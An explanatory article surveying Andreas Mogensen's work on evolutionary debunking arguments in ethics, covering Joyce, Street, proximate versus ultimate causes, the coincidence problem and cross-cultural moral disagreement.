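# Andreas Mogensen on evolution, disagreement and trust in moral intuitions

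## The evolutionary case against moral belief

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that the evolutionary origin of a moral belief gives us reason to stop holding it. The worry behind such arguments goes back to Charles Darwin, who published an account of the origins of the moral sense in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Philosophers took it up again after the rise of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, in the 1960s and 1970s. Most were not troubled by it. Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that an evolutionary explanation of an ethical belief does not by itself support or undermine the belief's justification. Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, took the opposite view two years later and called morality a collective illusion that our genes foist on us. The present debate owes most to Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, who from the early 2000s made debunking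 arguments a topic in their own right.

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), Andreas Mogensen argued that the best-known evolutionary debunking arguments fail and that a different one succeeds. Four related papers followed. "Evolutionary debunking arguments and the proximate/ultimate distinction" appeared in *Analysis* in 2015. Levy and Levy, in "The Debunking Challenge to Realism", summarise it as charging that debunkers confuse two sorts of explanation. "Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?" appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2016, and "Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement" in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* the same year. "Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters" appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, online in 2016 and in print in 2017.

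### Debunking and defeaters

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, defined debunking arguments as those that appeal to the evolutionary origins of evaluative beliefs to undermine their justification. A debunked belief loses its justification but might still be true. The question is whether someone who knows where the belief came from can justifiably keep holding it.

Mogensen puts this in terms of defeaters, a concept from the epistemologist John Pollock. A defeater is a reason to give up a belief one was otherwise justified in holding, though that reason can itself be overturned. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. For someone who remembers that a shop opens on Sundays, a notice on the door saying it is closed on Sundays is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the grounds for a belief without showing whether the belief is true.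 A researcher who learns that a colleague doctored the data behind a hypothesis loses her reason for accepting the hypothesis but gains no new reason to think it false. Some defeaters do both. Evidence that a method gave a wrong answer rebuts that answer and, if there is no reason to attribute the error to chance, also suggests that the method is biased. An evolutionary explanation of a belief would most naturally be an undercutting defeater, since it concerns how the belief came about.

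The evolutionary argument is meant to undermine the justification people have for their moral beliefs, so it presupposes that they start out with some. Mogensen assumes that they do, and that much of it comes from moral intuitions. A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim strikes her as true without her having reached it by explicit reasoning. If she comes across children setting fire to a cat, for example, what they are doing seems wrong to her at once, without her working this out from a principle.

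The framing also lets Mogensen avoid a dispute about justification. Internalists think that whether a belief is justified depends only on factors internal to the believer, so the remote history of the belief cannot matter until the believer becomes aware of it. Externalists count other facts as well, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. An externalist could therefore say that evolution left our moral beliefs unjustified even before anyone had heard of natural selection, which an internalist would deny. But both sides can accept that evidence of unreliability is a reason to give up a belief, even if the evidence is misleading and the process is reliable after all. They can then discuss what a person should think on learning the evolutionary story.

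### Realism and constructivism

Moral realism is the view that moral facts do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. In an example from Street's (2006) *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, realists hold that Hitler was morally depraved regardless of what any of us, or Hitler himself, might think now or after reflection. Non-naturalist realists add that moral facts are irreducibly normative and play no part in causal explanations. Naturalist realists say that moral facts are natural facts of some kind, much as water is H2O.

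Street is a constructivist. She holds that a person's own value judgements, once made coherent, determine what that person has reason to do. Someone can still be wrong about her reasons, because she can fail to see one that her other values, properly thought through, commit her to. But on this view, no truth about her reasons is independent of her attitudes as a whole.

### Two kinds of evolutionary explanation

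Black-headed gulls quickly carry empty eggshells away from the nest. The shells have a white lining that attracts predators, so ancestral gulls that removed them lost fewer chicks. This explains the behaviour by its function, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

Other explanations appeal to phylogeny, a species' line of descent. Whales have horizontal tail flukes and fish have vertical tail fins, although whales do not live in waters where a horizontal tail works better. This is because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing the spine up and down. Natural selection adapted that motion to swimming, and a tail that beats up and down has to be horizontal. Mogensen's own debunking argument relies on explanations of this kind and on the idea that a species with a very different social life would have evolved different moral beliefs.

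In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished between proximate and ultimate causes. A proximate cause of a trait operates within the organism's own lifetime. For the gull's behaviour, proximate causes include whatever triggers it when a chick hatches and whatever in the gull's development gave it the habit. An ultimate cause lies in evolutionary history, such as predators eating the chicks of gulls that lacked the habit. The two kinds of cause are compatible, just as the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and the network of European alliances can both help explain the First World War.

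The terms "proximate" and "ultimate" are not quite settled. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, complained that biologists use them for two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function, and recommended dropping "ultimate cause" altogether. The difference matters for cases like the whale's tail, where history explains the horizontal flukes but their function does not. Mogensen counts both function and phylogeny as ultimate.

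### Functional truth-irrelevance

Natural selection seems, on the whole, to have favoured accurate minds. An animal that misjudges where a predator is, or forgets where it found water, tends to leave fewer offspring. Most recent debunkers consider moral thinking an exception, and Mogensen agrees. He uses the term "functional truth-irrelevance" for the claim that natural selection favoured certain moral beliefs, or psychological structures that dispose people to hold them, but not because the beliefs were true.

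This argument leaves open whether moral beliefs are true. Mogensen explains why using a distinction from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic noise. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, so there was selection *for* pumping but only selection *of* noise-making. Similarly, suppose that parents really do have special duties to their children, and that ancestors who believed this raised more children. Natural selection would then have spread a true belief for reasons unrelated to its truth.

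Mogensen argues that human moral beliefs reflect emotional dispositions inherited from the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. Chimpanzees, for example, protest at unequal rewards, but only when they are the ones who get less. The common ancestor almost certainly had no beliefs about right and wrong, so its dispositions cannot have evolved to steer moral beliefs toward the truth several million years later.

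He then turns to moral norms, which he thinks spread because groups that had them out-competed groups that did not. Nomadic hunter-gatherers, for example, share meat. The belief that a hunter ought to share leads people to criticise those who keep their kill, the threat of criticism sustains cooperation, and everyone benefits from pooling the risk of an unlucky hunt. Mogensen can explain this without saying whether hunters really ought to share, and adding that they ought to would not make the spread of the norm any easier to understand. Biologists have long argued about selection between groups, but that dispute matters little here, because the rival account that Joyce and Ruse give in terms of individual advantage also makes no moral assumptions.

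A naturalist can reply that if moral facts are facts about which norms best serve cooperation, then an explanation in terms of cooperation already refers to moral facts. We might overlook this, just as someone who does not know that the temperature of a gas is a matter of its molecules' kinetic energy will not see how a rise in temperature explains a rise in pressure. Mogensen doubts this kind of naturalism because moral facts seem to depend on natural facts and not the other way round, which suggests that they are distinct. But he concedes that its defenders have answers, so he looks for evidence that does not depend on settling the issue.

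He finds it in how often moral thinking goes wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that people typically reach moral judgements through quick, emotional intuitions and reason afterwards, mainly to support what they have already decided. When asked why a case of sex between siblings is wrong, people reliably cite the risk of birth defects, even when the story they have just read describes several forms of birth control. Experimenters have also tricked people into thinking they had endorsed a moral position they had rejected moments earlier, and the subjects readily justified it.

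Moral intuitions can also be wrong. Mogensen borrows Street's example of the deep human tendency to think that members of other ethnic groups deserve worse treatment. Competition between groups would explain this tendency very well, but it would be hard to explain if natural selection had favoured true moral beliefs.

I would not give these two kinds of error equal weight.

People also rationalise outside morality. Mogensen himself cites studies in which people resist factual corrections to their political beliefs, but that hardly shows that human thinking about facts in general did not evolve for accuracy. In-group bias is better evidence for the debunker, because it is a fault in the intuitions themselves and just the kind that group competition would produce. However, it counts as a fault only if ethnic boundaries do not matter in this way, which is a moral premise. A debunker who uses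 this bias to cast doubt on every moral belief is therefore relying on a moral belief.

### Joyce and Ockham's razor

Joyce thinks that evolution undermines morality as a whole. In his account, natural selection disposed humans to believe in moral requirements because such beliefs commit people to actions that benefit them but that they would otherwise lack the motivation to take, such as caring for slow-maturing children or cooperating reciprocally over many years.

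Joyce presents his argument as an updated version of a problem that the philosopher Gilbert Harman posed in 1977. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and judges that a proton is passing through. To explain her judgement, it is reasonable to assume that there was a proton. Someone else sees children burning a cat and judges that they are doing wrong. Harman thought that assuming the act really is wrong adds nothing to the explanation of this judgement. Joyce thinks evolutionary theory completes the explanation by showing why human beings make moral judgements in the first place.

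Here Joyce brings in Ockham's razor, by which he means the rule against accepting things that our explanations don't need. People follow this rule when they give up belief in God because natural causes seem enough to explain life and the universe. It is different from the preference for fewer entities, which favours one unseen particle over two when one would account for the same missing energy. Joyce concludes that, since we can completely explain moral judgement without moral facts, we have no reason to believe in them. He sees that a naturalist could bring moral facts back in by identifying them with natural ones, so he argues against naturalism.

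### Beliefs we would hold even if they were false

Ruse and Joyce also have an argument that does not require moral facts to explain anything. Ruse asks his reader to imagine two worlds that are identical except that only one contains an objective morality. He says people in both worlds would think and act in exactly the same ways. Joyce made the same comparison in 2001, using categorical requirements, which are demands that bind people whatever they happen to want. He argues that natural selection will dispose people to make the same moral judgements whether or not the actual world contains such requirements, because the judgements are just as useful either way. He infers that the process behind moral judgement operates independently of the truth, and that the judgements are unjustified.

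Neither of them states the principle that connects his comparison to his conclusion, so Mogensen supplies one based on an idea of Robert Nozick's. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. The principle is that if someone has good reason to think their belief is insensitive, that reason is a defeater for the belief.

Ordinary cases make this reasoning attractive. Suppose a father believes that his daughter is a talented pianist, then learns that parents are biased toward thinking highly of their children's abilities. The news seems to undercut his belief. A natural explanation is that he would think her talented even if she were mediocre, so he should not trust his judgement. According to Ruse and Joyce, everyone is in the same position when judging right and wrong.

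### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument concerns all judgements about what we have reason to do, not just moral ones. She thinks evolution poses a problem for these judgements only if realism is true.

Street's premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Human beings across cultures tend to think that their children's survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped people's reflective judgements indirectly, through more basic tendencies such as a chimpanzee's pull toward helping another that has groomed it. She admits that the details are speculative and argues only that realists have a problem if the evolutionary facts are roughly like this.

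The realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If she says they are unrelated, then letting natural selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might get there, but only by luck, and because so many sets of values are possible, it would take extraordinary luck for ours to be correct. On this answer, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.

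A realist may object that people can correct the values evolution gave them by thinking critically about them. Street grants that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But a person can assess some of her values only by relying on others, and if evolution contaminated all of them, the ones she relies on are contaminated too.

So the realist will probably prefer to say that there is a relation, and that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's long neck. Street calls this the tracking account, and points out that it is a scientific hypothesis that must compete with others. Her alternative, the adaptive link account, is that value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting circumstances with useful responses, much as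 a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Someone who takes a favour as a reason to return it will tend to return it, and will benefit from the exchange whether or not there really is such a reason. Street argues that her account is better on ordinary scientific grounds because it is clearer, better explains why people make these judgements and not others, and does not need the independent truths that the tracking account adds.

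The realist must accept widespread error in our moral beliefs, rely on bad science, or believe in a remarkable coincidence. The constructivist can explain why what evolution led us to value matches what is valuable for us, because she holds that the second derives from the first. Street therefore asks people to give up realism, but not the belief that they should care for their children.

Kahane agrees with her that debunking arguments presuppose an objectivist view of value, while Joyce doubts that they do. Kahane also warns against using evolution selectively, as Peter Singer has done against moral beliefs that conflict with utilitarianism. He thinks that if such arguments work at all, they will force us to revise our values radically, and not only the ones a particular philosopher wants to reject.

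## What natural selection does and does not explain

Joyce and Ruse both argue that because moral facts play no part in explaining why certain moral beliefs were advantageous, they play no part in explaining why people hold those beliefs. Mogensen accepts the premise but rejects the inference in his 2015 paper in *Analysis*. The premise is only about ultimate causes, and a moral fact could still be among the proximate causes of a belief. In his thesis, Mogensen called this error the Total/Functional Fallacy, the mistake of taking an explanation of a belief's evolutionary function to be a total explanation of the belief.

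### Giol's spearpoint

The thesis illustrates the mistake with an invented case. Several small societies compete on the island of Niron. Giol, who makes spears for the Orin people, changes the shape of a spearpoint because he finds the new shape beautiful. The new shape also happens to be unusually deadly, and the Orin conquer their neighbours and settle their land. Ten generations later, everyone on the island descends from the Orin and uses Giol's spearpoint. Craftsmen still make it in that shape because they find it beautiful.

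An anthropologist could explain the spread of a spearpoint design entirely by how deadly it is. But she would be wrong to conclude that the craftsmen's taste plays no part in why they make spearpoints of that shape.

Moral beliefs might be similar. Suppose the belief that hunters should share their meat spread because groups that held it did better. Individual hunters might still have come to believe it by recognising that keeping everything was unfair. Robert Nozick suggested something like this in 1981, when he wrote that what spreads in the population may be a capacity to recognise ethical truths, together with a disposition to act on them. Natural selection would have favoured this capacity for the behaviour it led to, not for its accuracy. Even so, the fact that sharing is right would explain why a person who used the capacity believed it.

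Mogensen finds the fallacy in several other writers. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, argued in 2006 that people who think killing and lying are wrong will kill and lie less, so others will be less likely to kill or deceive them in return. He concluded that we don't need to postulate moral facts to explain such beliefs. Mogensen replies that, at most, we don't need to postulate them to explain why the beliefs were advantageous. Joyce did ask how natural selection produced moral judgement, and answered that it worked on the brain's emotional centres. But that answer covers only what happens inside the person judging, and leaves open whether the wrongness of an act can trigger the emotion.

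The spearpoint example shows that the inference is invalid, but it does little to make Nozick's suggestion believable. The craftsmen's taste is a state of mind, and nobody doubts that states of mind affect what people make. A debunker can grant that a *feeling* of unfairness led hunters to share while denying that unfairness itself played any part.

### Harman's question

That denial returns the debate to Harman's question of whether the wrongness of burning a cat helps to explain an onlooker's judgement that it is wrong. Harman was asking about proximate causes, and philosophers already disagreed about the answer before the recent debate about evolution. Someone who agrees with Harman can use evolutionary theory to rule out moral facts as ultimate causes too, though Mogensen doubts that anyone on Harman's side was much worried about that. Evolutionary theory gives people who disagree with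 Harman, or are undecided, no new reason to agree with him.

The objection is most useful to realists who think moral facts can have effects. Many non-naturalists think moral facts cannot have effects, so they have already conceded what Joyce wanted to prove and need another answer to him.

### How far Levy and Levy restore the argument

Levy and Levy accept that a claim about ultimate causes does not entail a claim about proximate causes, but point out that it can still be evidence for one. Their example is Swainson's thrush, which breeds in the colder parts of North America and winters in Central and South America. Suppose a researcher knows that the bird's migration evolved when the climates of North and Central America differed much less than they do now. It would then be unlikely that living thrushes are rigidly programmed to fly from north to south and back, and more likely that they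 can detect differences in climate and adjust their route.

Levy and Levy think debunkers have been relying on this kind of reasoning without saying so. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Natural selection explains why our ancestors tended to form the moral beliefs they did.
2. Natural selection would not have favoured ways of forming moral beliefs that track the truth.
3. So our ancestors' moral beliefs were generally off track.
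4. We inherited our ways of forming moral beliefs from them.
5. So our own moral beliefs are probably off track too.
6. So we lose our justification for them.

This version avoids the fallacy because the evolutionary story only makes the conclusion about us likely. Levy and Levy leave open how likely, and they give a reason for caution. An evolved trait can be very responsive to its surroundings. A fruit fly's eye ordinarily has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and only 750 at 30°C. Similarly, people who evolved to make certain moral judgements regardless of their truth might still revise those judgements towards the truth in the right environment.

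The second step has a more serious weakness, which is that it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, natural selection did not favour any way of forming moral beliefs *because* it tracked the truth. Mogensen agrees with that, but it does not follow that our ancestors' moral beliefs did not track the truth, since a capacity like the one Nozick describes could have spread for other reasons. On the second reading, no such capacity is likely to have evolved at all. The third step would then follow, but the debunker would need evidence for this stronger claim.

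Sympathy and fear of criticism would be enough to get hunters to share meat, and we know that people have both. We have no comparable evidence that people have a faculty for detecting moral facts. This makes Nozick's suggestion less likely, but how much less depends on how plausible it seemed to begin with, which in turn depends on one's answer to Harman's question. Levy and Levy have therefore shown that one can cite evolution as evidence against moral beliefs without committing a fallacy, but not that this evidence counts for much with someone who already thinks people can perceive that an act is wrong.

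Later work has cast doubt on the evolutionary premises. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy found empirical and theoretical reasons to doubt the hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. They also thought it unlikely that debunkers could find a plausible alternative. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, concluded that the strongest empirical case against realism has to draw on other kinds of history as well as evolution. For instance, an account of how people came to condemn slavery would cover causes much closer to that belief than anything that happened to our ape ancestors.

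### Ockham's razor and the melting ice

Mogensen also doubts Joyce's and Ruse's arguments for reasons unrelated to biology. Ockham's razor applies only to things we believe in because of what they explain, and not all our beliefs are held on that basis. Astronomers reasonably believe in stars so distant that their light has never reached us, although these stars explain nothing that anyone has observed. Similarly, most people's belief that cruelty is wrong is not part of a theory about why they have certain thoughts.

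To apply the razor to morality, Joyce would need something like classical empiricism, the view that all our beliefs about the world beyond our own minds must be inferred from our experiences. Harman holds such a view. But the hypothesis that someone is a brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences, seems to explain those experiences as well as an ordinary world does. Classical empiricism therefore leads to scepticism about chairs and tables as well as right and wrong. Harman replies that we may prefer the explanation we already believe. Mogensen compares this to a real case in which police matched DNA from a crime scene to a man who turned out to have an identical twin. It would have been absurd to keep thinking the first man more likely to be guilty just because the police had suspected him first.

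The argument from insensitivity has trouble with ordinary predictions. Suppose you leave some ice in the garden on a hot day and an hour later believe that it has melted. You would believe this for the same reasons even if the ice had somehow stayed frozen, so your belief is insensitive. You know this, but your belief still seems justified. Mogensen does not think this case settles the matter, because the principle behind the argument also explains well why the father should stop trusting his opinion of his daughter's piano playing. His main objection to both arguments is still that they confuse ultimate with proximate causes.

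### Populations and individuals

In *Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?*, Mogensen (2016) raised a separate objection based on a dispute in the philosophy of biology. Elliott Sober imagined a classroom in which every child can read at third-grade level. One explanation is that the school admits only children who can read at that level. This explains why there are no weaker readers in the room, but not how any of the children learned to read. Sober thinks that natural selection, like the admission rule, explains why a population is made up of individuals with a certain trait, but not why any of those individuals has it.

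If Sober is right, natural selection can explain why the world is full of people who think parents should look after their children, but not why you think so. His argument assumes that nobody could have had different ancestors. If selection had favoured other moral beliefs, other people would have been born instead of you, so selection could not have given you different beliefs. Debunkers assume that selection does explain individuals' beliefs, and Mogensen accuses them of begging a question that philosophers of biology have not settled.

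Karen Neander takes the other side of that dispute, arguing that natural selection helps to explain why a particular person has opposable thumbs. The person has them because her parents did, and they had them because theirs did. Further back, nearly all of a long run of random genetic changes happened to make the thumb more opposable, and Neander argues that only natural selection can explain this pattern.

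*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (*Philosophical Quarterly*) argues that debunkers face a problem even if Neander is right, because selection would still explain an individual's traits only by explaining how common those traits are. Joyce had compared our moral beliefs to a belief about the Battle of Waterloo that someone has only because she swallowed a pill. But the pill acts on the believer, whereas selection affects which believers there are, so each of them might have acquired her moral beliefs in an entirely respectable way. *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* (2021) defends the debunkers, arguing that this whole line of objection misunderstands how selection explains things and how its explanations bear on justification.

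Mogensen's own thesis also contains a reply, in a footnote where he called Sober's view plausible for genetic evolution but highly implausible for cultural evolution. A child cannot have had different ancestors, but the same child could have grown up with different norms if those norms had prevailed in her society. Mogensen thinks cultural selection did much to spread moral norms, so the objection of 2016 does not apply to much of what debunkers want to explain. The objection is stronger against Street, who emphasises inherited emotional tendencies.

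### The coincidence problem

Street argues that realists must believe in a remarkable coincidence. Her argument does not require showing that moral facts explain nothing. Mogensen considers it the most promising argument from functional truth-irrelevance, but he thinks the problem it raises is an illusion.

Mogensen first separates the intuitions that evolution gave us from the beliefs we have after reflecting on them. Street denies that reflection could correct contaminated values, and Mogensen replies with an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Six witnesses report the number plate of a getaway car. Two of them independently give the same number, and the other four give wildly different ones. The detective should believe the two, even though this means most of her witnesses were wrong. In the same way, people might start with mostly false moral intuitions and reason their way to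 mostly true beliefs. Many political liberals already think something like this has happened. According to Haidt, they rely largely on two of the five moral concerns he considers innate, and see the rest as sources of prejudice.

The comparison with witnesses is imperfect, because their agreement is good evidence only if they reported independently. Moral intuitions may fit together because the same evolutionary pressures produced them. Mogensen has shown that reflection *could* correct unreliable intuitions. This refutes Street's claim that it could not, but we would need another reason to think that it has.

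Mogensen then defines a coincidence as two facts that do not explain each other and have no relevant explanation in common. A coincidence in this sense need not be improbable. It is a coincidence that the thirteenth digit of both π and *e* is 9, but nobody doubts the mathematics because of it. So we have to ask separately whether the match between our evolved beliefs and the moral truth is unexplained, and whether it is improbable.

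Mogensen agrees that realists must leave the match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts unexplained. Some try to avoid this by appealing to a third factor. They might say, for instance, that certain norms spread because they promoted peaceful cooperation, and are correct for the same reason. But then it is a coincidence that the feature that made these norms spread also makes them correct.

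He thinks constructivists are in the same position. On their view, coherence with a person's other values makes her value judgement true. Natural selection may explain why she makes the judgement without explaining why, given that she makes it, it is true rather than false. Mogensen draws a comparison with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than libraries, but people wanted to know why he robbed anything.

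This is a rather technical victory. On Street's view, selection helped shape the whole set of values that a judgement has to fit to be true, so it is no surprise when a judgement that has survived reflection is true. Mogensen accepts that constructivists have this advantage, but he thinks it concerns probability rather than explanation.

### When a coincidence is surprising

Mogensen uses the philosopher Paul Horwich's account of surprise to work out when we should refuse to believe in a coincidence. On this account, an event is surprising if it was very improbable given what we believed and some other hypothesis, not too implausible at the outset, would have made it much more likely. Probability here means the degree of confidence an ideally rational person would have.

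The probability that a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row is (1/2)<sup>100</sup>, or about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>. Any other exact sequence of 100 tosses is just as improbable, but a jumbled one does not surprise us, because no reasonable rival hypothesis predicts it. A run of heads is different, because the coin might be biased. Suppose we had thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the coin was biased to land heads 99% of the time. Such a coin produces 100 heads in a row about 37% of the time, so the probability of having a biased coin *and* getting this result was about 4 in 10 million. That is far greater than 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>, so after seeing 100 heads in a row we should be almost certain that the coin is biased.

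Street's argument works like this only if our moral beliefs are very unlikely to be reliable, even after reflection, when realism and functional truth-irrelevance are both true. Constructivism would then be the rival hypothesis that makes their reliability likely. Mogensen agrees that evolution gives a realist no reason to expect our moral beliefs to be reliable, but Street needs a reason to expect them to be unreliable.

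Street cannot use objective chances to show that evolution was unlikely to give us reliable moral beliefs. David Copp, a naturalist, holds that the correct moral code is the one that best helps a society meet its needs, such as peaceful cooperation. If he is right, evolution was always likely to give us moral beliefs that are roughly true. Street calls this reply "trivially question-begging" because it assumes that our values are more or less correct. Mogensen thinks she misreads Copp, who claims only that *if* our moral beliefs are roughly true, this is not a matter of chance. That does not make it probable in advance that they are true. If only one coin in a bag of 1,000 is heavily biased towards heads, someone who draws a coin and tosses it 100 times should not expect 100 heads. If she gets them, though, she should conclude that they were likely all along. But Copp's point does mean that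 nobody can call the chance of reliable moral beliefs low without first assuming that our moral beliefs are unreliable.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Mogensen thinks the only other way to get the low probability comes from an argument about cosmology. Life seems to be possible only if certain physical constants, such as the strength of gravity, fall within narrow ranges, as they do in our universe. Some people take this as evidence of a designer or of a great many universes. Since they have no evidence that anything picked the constants at random, they rely on the principle of indifference, which says that we should consider possibilities equally probable if we have no more reason to expect one than another. Life-permitting values take up so little of the possible range that the probability of getting them by luck then looks tiny.

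Street seems to reason in the same way. She says that, as far as our concepts go, the thing most worth pursuing could be counting blades of grass or writing the number 587 over and over. If all such possibilities are equally probable, the truth would match the values natural selection favoured only by remarkable luck.

But the principle of indifference can give contradictory answers. Suppose we know only that a glass holds between half as much and twice as much water as wine. The probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if we spread our confidence evenly over the ratio of water to wine, but 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water.

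A further problem arises if there are infinitely many ways for the moral truth to be. If all are equally probable, each must have a probability of zero, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Any finite group of them then has a probability of zero too. It would follow that natural selection was no more likely to get one moral belief in 1,000 right by luck than 999 in 1,000, which is absurd. Robin Collins, who defends the fine-tuning argument, replies that a problem that gets worse as the range of possibilities grows should not disappear when the range becomes infinite. Mogensen concedes that Street could say the same. He also admits that it is unclear how to measure a range of possible moral truths at all, but thinks this is a difficulty for Street, who needs such a measure.

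Finally, he argues that Street's argument is in trouble whether or not the fine-tuning argument works. If the fine-tuning argument works, it supports belief in God, who could have made sure that our moral beliefs were true. If it fails, her argument probably fails for the same reasons. Mogensen does not think that appealing to many universes would help her. Someone who survives a firing squad of twenty expert marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, not that there are many other firing squads. This dilemma is the least convincing part of his case because it requires theism to be reasonably probable to begin with, and his main support for that is a survey in which nearly 15% of professional philosophers accepted theism or leaned towards it.

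Street would probably answer that her argument does not need a precise probability. A realist who has no reason to think that natural selection would lead people to the truth cannot vouch for her moral beliefs, whether the odds against them are enormous or impossible to calculate. And as Street told Copp, the realist may not assume those beliefs are true to show that they are reliable.

Mogensen can reply that people start out with some justification for their moral beliefs, and that finding no support for them in evolution does not take it away. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* gives the example of a card drawn from a deck. Learning that it is a heart gives you neither more nor less reason to think it is an ace. The dispute is therefore about whether we may keep trusting a source of belief when we have no independent reason to think it reliable. If we may not, we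 may not trust our senses either, because nobody can check their reliability without using them.

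## Beliefs that depend on an accident of background

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, there was little doubt that unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became intelligent enough, but that its moral beliefs would depend on the instincts it started with.

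Darwin's example of the bees alarmed his reviewers. An anonymous writer in the *Edinburgh Review* complained in 1871 that on this view the sense of right and wrong was only "the result of the working together of a series of accidents". Frances Cobbe wrote in the *Theological Review* that Darwin had reduced conscience to a "provincial prejudice", and that virtue would not survive the triumph of his theory. Henry Sidgwick was calmer, and replied that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population.

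Mogensen thinks the Victorians identified the real problem. Recent debunkers mention it only in passing and rely instead on arguments about the function of moral beliefs, which he rejects.

### Phyletic contingency

Mogensen calls the bee problem "phyletic contingency", the claim that if morality had evolved in a distantly related species with a very different social life, that species would have had correspondingly different moral beliefs.

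Phyletic contingency is troubling only if another species would answer the *same* moral question differently because it had different intuitions. Such a disagreement is a brute conflict in intuition. Intelligent bees might have strict rules about building honeycomb, but those rules would trouble nobody because they would not conflict with human morality, which does not cover the subject. It also would not matter much if the bees disagreed with us only because they had their facts wrong or reasoned badly.

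A brute conflict need not last forever, because one side may later think of a consideration that settles it. Mogensen can therefore avoid taking a side in an older dispute about whether disagreements that nobody could ever resolve would refute moral realism.

Mogensen admits that his prediction about the morality of an animal that never existed is speculative. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that we could not have predicted the black widow spider even from a fossil of its ancestor. But Gould also thought that some outcomes of evolution are nearly inevitable, such as the matching left and right sides of animals that move about. Mogensen expects a species' moral norms to fit its social life with similar regularity.

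### Emotions shared with other apes

His main evidence is again that human moral beliefs reflect emotions shared with other apes. People with frontotemporal dementia, which dulls emotional responses, tend to think it permissible to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, which most people think is wrong. Female chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest intervene in just under 30% of male attacks on other females, by barking, threatening the male or sometimes attacking him. All human cultures seem to have norms against harm, but they differ greatly over whom the norms protect. We would expect this if people inherited a tendency to sympathise with victims but no particular moral rule.

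Incest is another example. Chimpanzees and bonobos avoid mating with close relatives. In humans, Debra Lieberman and colleagues found that people who had lived with a sibling during childhood were more disgusted by the thought of sex with that sibling and disapproved more strongly of incest between other people.

A sceptic could accept all this and still expect other species to have norms that merely suit different circumstances. A species that, like squirrel monkeys, had little competition for dominance would not need norms to restrain bullies. Mogensen replies that people apply their moral beliefs beyond the circumstances in which those beliefs were useful. They condemn incest even when there is no risk of pregnancy, and want wrongdoers punished even when punishment will do no good. If other species did the same, their moral beliefs would conflict with ours.

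### Whether morality had to be selected for

In 2010, before Levy and Levy raised their doubts, Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon questioned the evidence that morality is a product of natural selection. People may instead have invented morality, much as they invented writing, using mental abilities that had evolved for other purposes.

This objection would weaken Mogensen's account of how moral norms spread through competition between groups. It would do much less damage to phyletic contingency, which does not require natural selection to have favoured moral beliefs. If our ancestors invented morality, they had the emotions of an ape when they did so, and a species with other emotions would probably have invented something else. To refute phyletic contingency, a critic would have to show that inherited emotions have little lasting influence on what people believe after reflection. That may be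 true of some moral beliefs, but it does not follow from morality being a cultural invention.

### Conflicts within our own species

Mogensen also argues that brute conflicts in intuition occur between human societies, even though human ways of life are only a small fraction of those found among social animals. If societies within one species can disagree in this way, distantly related species should disagree even more.

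The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people, in the mid-twentieth century. Hopi children caught birds, tied them with string and played with them so roughly that the birds rarely survived. Young men played a game in which they buried a live chicken up to its neck, pulled it out from horseback, and then fought over the pieces. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated this, such as that animals feel little pain. He found that the Hopi were more likely than white Americans to think of animals as similar to humans. One young man who enjoyed the chicken game told him that animals feel pain as much as people do. Brandt concluded that the two cultures had a basic difference in attitude.

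Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan morality*, tested moral intuitions more directly by presenting moral dilemmas in Tseltal, a Mayan language, to people in small farming communities in Chiapas, Mexico. Large online surveys had already found that people judge a harm more severely if someone causes it by acting than if someone lets it happen, and more severely if it is intended than if it is only a foreseen side effect. The rural Maya also judged intended harm more severely, but they did not consider causing harm by acting worse than letting it happen.

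Abarbanell and Hauser then checked whether the rural Maya simply saw no causal difference between acting and failing to act. The rural Maya held the person who acted more responsible for causing the harm, but did not think this made the action worse. Urban Maya answered like the people in the online surveys. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suspected that the difference came from the "highly intertwined social relations" of rural life and the obligations that go with them.

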